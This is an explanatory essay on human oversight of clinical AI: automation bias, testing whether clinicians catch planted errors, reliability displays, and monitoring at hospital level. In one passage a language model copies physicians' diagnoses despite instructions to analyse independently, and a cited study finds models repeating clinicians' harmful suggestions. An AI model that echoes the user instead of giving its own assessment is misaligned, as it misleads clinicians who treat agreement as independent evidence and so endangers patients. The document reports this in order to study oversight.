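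The wrong outputs should be mistakes that the model made during validation, since invented errors may be easier to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test with planted errors in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right about the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

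The cost would be modest for a company already seeking approval for a device. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that critical care physicians in an experiment typically took less than two minutes per case. Another team paid senior physicians $199 for a one-hour session. At that rate, two groups of 100 clinicians would cost about $40,000 in fees. Together they would make 1,000 decisions about wrong outputs, probably enough to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of those outputs that clinicians follow.

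A clinician who passes the test in a quiet room may still miss errors at the end of a night shift, so passing would only be a minimum standard. A failure would be more informative. If clinicians misread the explanation, the developer could redesign or remove it and still sell the alert on the basis of its accuracy. If clinicians can't catch wrong outputs, the hospital should not count them as a safeguard when it decides whether the alert is safe enough to use.

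### Sending the output to someone who can check it

A hospital can also choose who reviews an output. In the cachexia study, the only clinicians who felt able to judge the model's list of organ measurements worked in nuclear medicine. Specialists like these could check the measurements, and the oncologist could then weigh them against what she knows about the patient, without either of them needing to understand the neural network.

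The case for this arrangement rests more on common sense than on trials. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that second readers improve safety only if they don't fail on the same cases as the first reader for the same reasons. Suppose the model and the specialist each misjudge 10% of scans. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about 1% of scans. If the same blurred scans mislead both of them, both could be wrong about as many as 10%. The mammogram experiment suggests that seeing the model's conclusion can also lead the specialist to repeat its mistakes, because radiologists made more errors when they saw a wrong suggestion. The specialist should therefore check the measurements before seeing the model's conclusion.

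The main demand is on specialists' time, which a hospital could limit by sending them only the positive results. The specialists would then catch false alarms but never see the patients the model had missed.

### Showing how reliable the AI has been on similar patients

A doctor deciding whether to believe a sepsis alert might find the model's record with similar patients more useful than an explanation of its reasoning. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend that designers of clinical decision support show this record. They base the advice on an experiment with 272 people, in which decisions improved when participants were told the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy.

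The experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), tested US adults recruited online, not clinicians. They did a non-medical task, predicting whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was correct for 80% of the 40 people. To estimate the AI's accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to sort cases by how often the AI got them wrong.

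| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups shown the similar-case figures or an ordinary confidence score did significantly better than people without AI, and the confidence score is easier to produce. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and doctors rarely get such quick feedback.

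The original results suggest the opposite of Gurney and colleagues' claim that the similar-case figures were especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight wrong predictions so that the extra information was a fair warning for half of them and falsely reassuring for the other half. Compared with people who saw the prediction alone, people who saw either kind of information were more likely to follow the wrong prediction when the information was falsely reassuring and less likely to follow it when the information gave a fair warning. People evidently used the figures even when they were misleading.

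Participants in these groups did not report understanding the AI better than other participants did. Behzad and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding but did not test it. Still, the result fits the idea that people can learn when to rely on a model without learning how it works.

The nearest evidence from clinicians is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians assessed six imaginary patients with recommendations from ChatGPT, and researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The trial did not test the two additions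 separately, so it is unclear whether the traffic light caused the improvement. Other language models may also be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes than the inserted errors, because they might make the same mistakes.

Warnings about an AI's reliability can lead to mistakes when the AI is right. In a simulated pharmacy task, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* found that pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject correctly filled medications. A developer could go further and hide uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found an overall benefit from this but also more false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present.

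Similar cases can also be scarce. Suppose a flagged patient is on dialysis, and 2 of the last 20 flags for dialysis patients were correct. That is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the figure hardly helps the doctor. If the hospital widens the group to 200 flagged patients with any kidney disease, and 20 of those flags were correct, the interval narrows to between 6% and 15%. But many of those patients are less like hers, and she still has to judge how much the comparison applies.

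### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, although this made no detectable difference to accuracy in their skin study. But a hospital that records these first diagnoses can later count how often clinicians abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice does not stop people from being swayed by it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified each image before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy fell by about 7 points when the advice was wrong and rose by 3 points when it was right. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, whether or not the move made them more accurate.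 The AI influenced them more under time pressure.

Language models complicate this because they can be swayed too. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) first reported the trial in which AI helped physicians as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was a statistically significant difference.

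The researchers then noticed that the AI was copying physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a physician's answer, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time.

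*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's input can mislead language models, using 61 published cases and 21 model versions. When a simulated clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o but almost nothing for some other versions. The models also repeated many of the clinician's harmful suggestions. Telling three newer models that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy.

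A simpler fix is to have the model answer from the case alone, store the answer, and reveal it only after the clinician has recorded hers. The two opinions would then be independent, which matters if she treats their agreement as evidence.

This order suits a radiologist who reads every scan anyway. It can't work for a sepsis alert, whose purpose is to reach a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. Software can instead check decisions that clinicians have already made. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied such a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Clinicians still have to decide whether each warning is right, and at first many apparently did not see or act on the most serious ones.

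### Why vigilance is a weak safeguard

All these measures rely on clinicians to pay attention. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that this is unrealistic. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) says the usual approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a legal expert compares this approach to a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie".

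More accurate AI is in one respect harder to oversee. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) explains that people monitor automated systems poorly and become less watchful as errors become rarer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for diagnosing lung tissue in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. A pathologist would have to check about 44 predictions to find one mistake, and finding the other 43 correct would make checking seem like a waste of time.

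Tiredness also affects whether physicians use AI. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in one emergency department, each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open an AI tool by 28%. At that rate, the odds in the eighth hour would be about a tenth of those in the first. Physicians can't be misled by a tool they don't open, but the finding suggests that any safeguard that needs an extra click, such as opening an explanation, may also go unused late in a shift.

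### What the hospital can watch

Hospitals can check an AI model on many more patients than one clinician sees, and fatigue affects their checks less. Before using a sepsis alert, a hospital can run it silently on its own patients for a few months and compare the results with the developer's figures. AHRQ recommends that hospitals keep making this comparison after deployment and give staff a clear way to report suspicious outputs.

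Suppose a hospital gets 500 flags a month and 12% of them (60) are correct. After a change in the laboratory's equipment, the share falls to 8% (40). A doctor who sees 20 flags a month would go from about 2.4 correct ones to 1.6 and could not tell this from bad luck, but the hospital could by tracking all 500. If it paused the alert whenever fewer than 40 of the month's 500 flags were correct, it would almost never pause a normally working alert, and it would detect the fall within about two months on average.

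Someone must have the power to act on such a rule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a plan for radiology in which senior radiologists and safety teams can restrict or suspend a tool and require the developer to retrain it. A ward doctor who doubts an alert usually has no such power. She can ignore the alert for her own patient, but the tool can still mislead her colleagues.

This oversight is expensive, and the evidence for it is still limited. Someone has to determine which flagged patients had sepsis and which patients with sepsis the alert missed. Interviewees in the "responsibility vacuum" study said that thorough local governance takes a lot of resources and that hospitals struggle to keep the engineers who do it. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies of live monitoring, mostly from wealthy countries and disproportionately about radiology. Small hospitals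 may have to share a monitoring team or rely on the developer's data.

The strongest objection to moving oversight upwards is that checking average results does not protect an unusual patient. Sivaraman and colleagues found that, across 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, following their model's treatment recommendations appeared better than what the patients' own doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would have missed this. Breaking the results down by group helps until the groups become too small, and a patient with a rare combination of diseases may be the only such patient a hospital sees that year.

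Only a clinician can protect that patient, and the second half of the same study suggests that clinicians sometimes can. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases. The model's recommended treatment was often poor, and always following it would have led to one of the best treatments only 32% of the time. Physicians who saw it chose one of those treatments 56% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, many used their knowledge of sepsis to choose a nearby treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, without any explanation of how the model worked.

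Physicians chose the model's exact plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% without AI, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was bad. Two less directive formats, one listing options to consider and the other listing options to avoid, did not help. The researchers had expected these formats to protect physicians by leaving them more of the reasoning, but physicians who saw options to avoid made significantly worse decisions than those who saw a single recommendation.

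### Who can answer which question

Clinicians can check the parts of an AI system's work that they could do themselves if they had time. But some faults appear only across many patients or when someone changes the model's inputs and reruns it.

| Question about the AI | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Are these measurements right, and do they belong to this patient? | The ward doctor or nurse |
| Could something else, such as blood loss, explain them? | The ward doctor |
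| Did the software outline this muscle correctly? | A specialist who reads such scans |
| Are more of the flags false than last year? | A hospital monitoring team |
| Does the model do worse for patients on dialysis? | A monitoring team with enough such patients, perhaps from several hospitals |
| Does the score depend on colleagues' orders? | The developer, or a team that can rerun the model without them |
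| Is this warning right about a disease that has not yet shown any signs? | Nobody, until time or further tests give an answer |

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that human judgement protects patients only when people have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A ward doctor can meet all four conditions for the first two questions if the hospital gives her the time. More time at the bedside would not help with the question about colleagues' orders, because she cannot rerun the model. When a model predicts a disease before anyone can detect it, a hospital can limit the harm from mistakes by monitoring the patient more closely or ordering another test before it starts any treatment.
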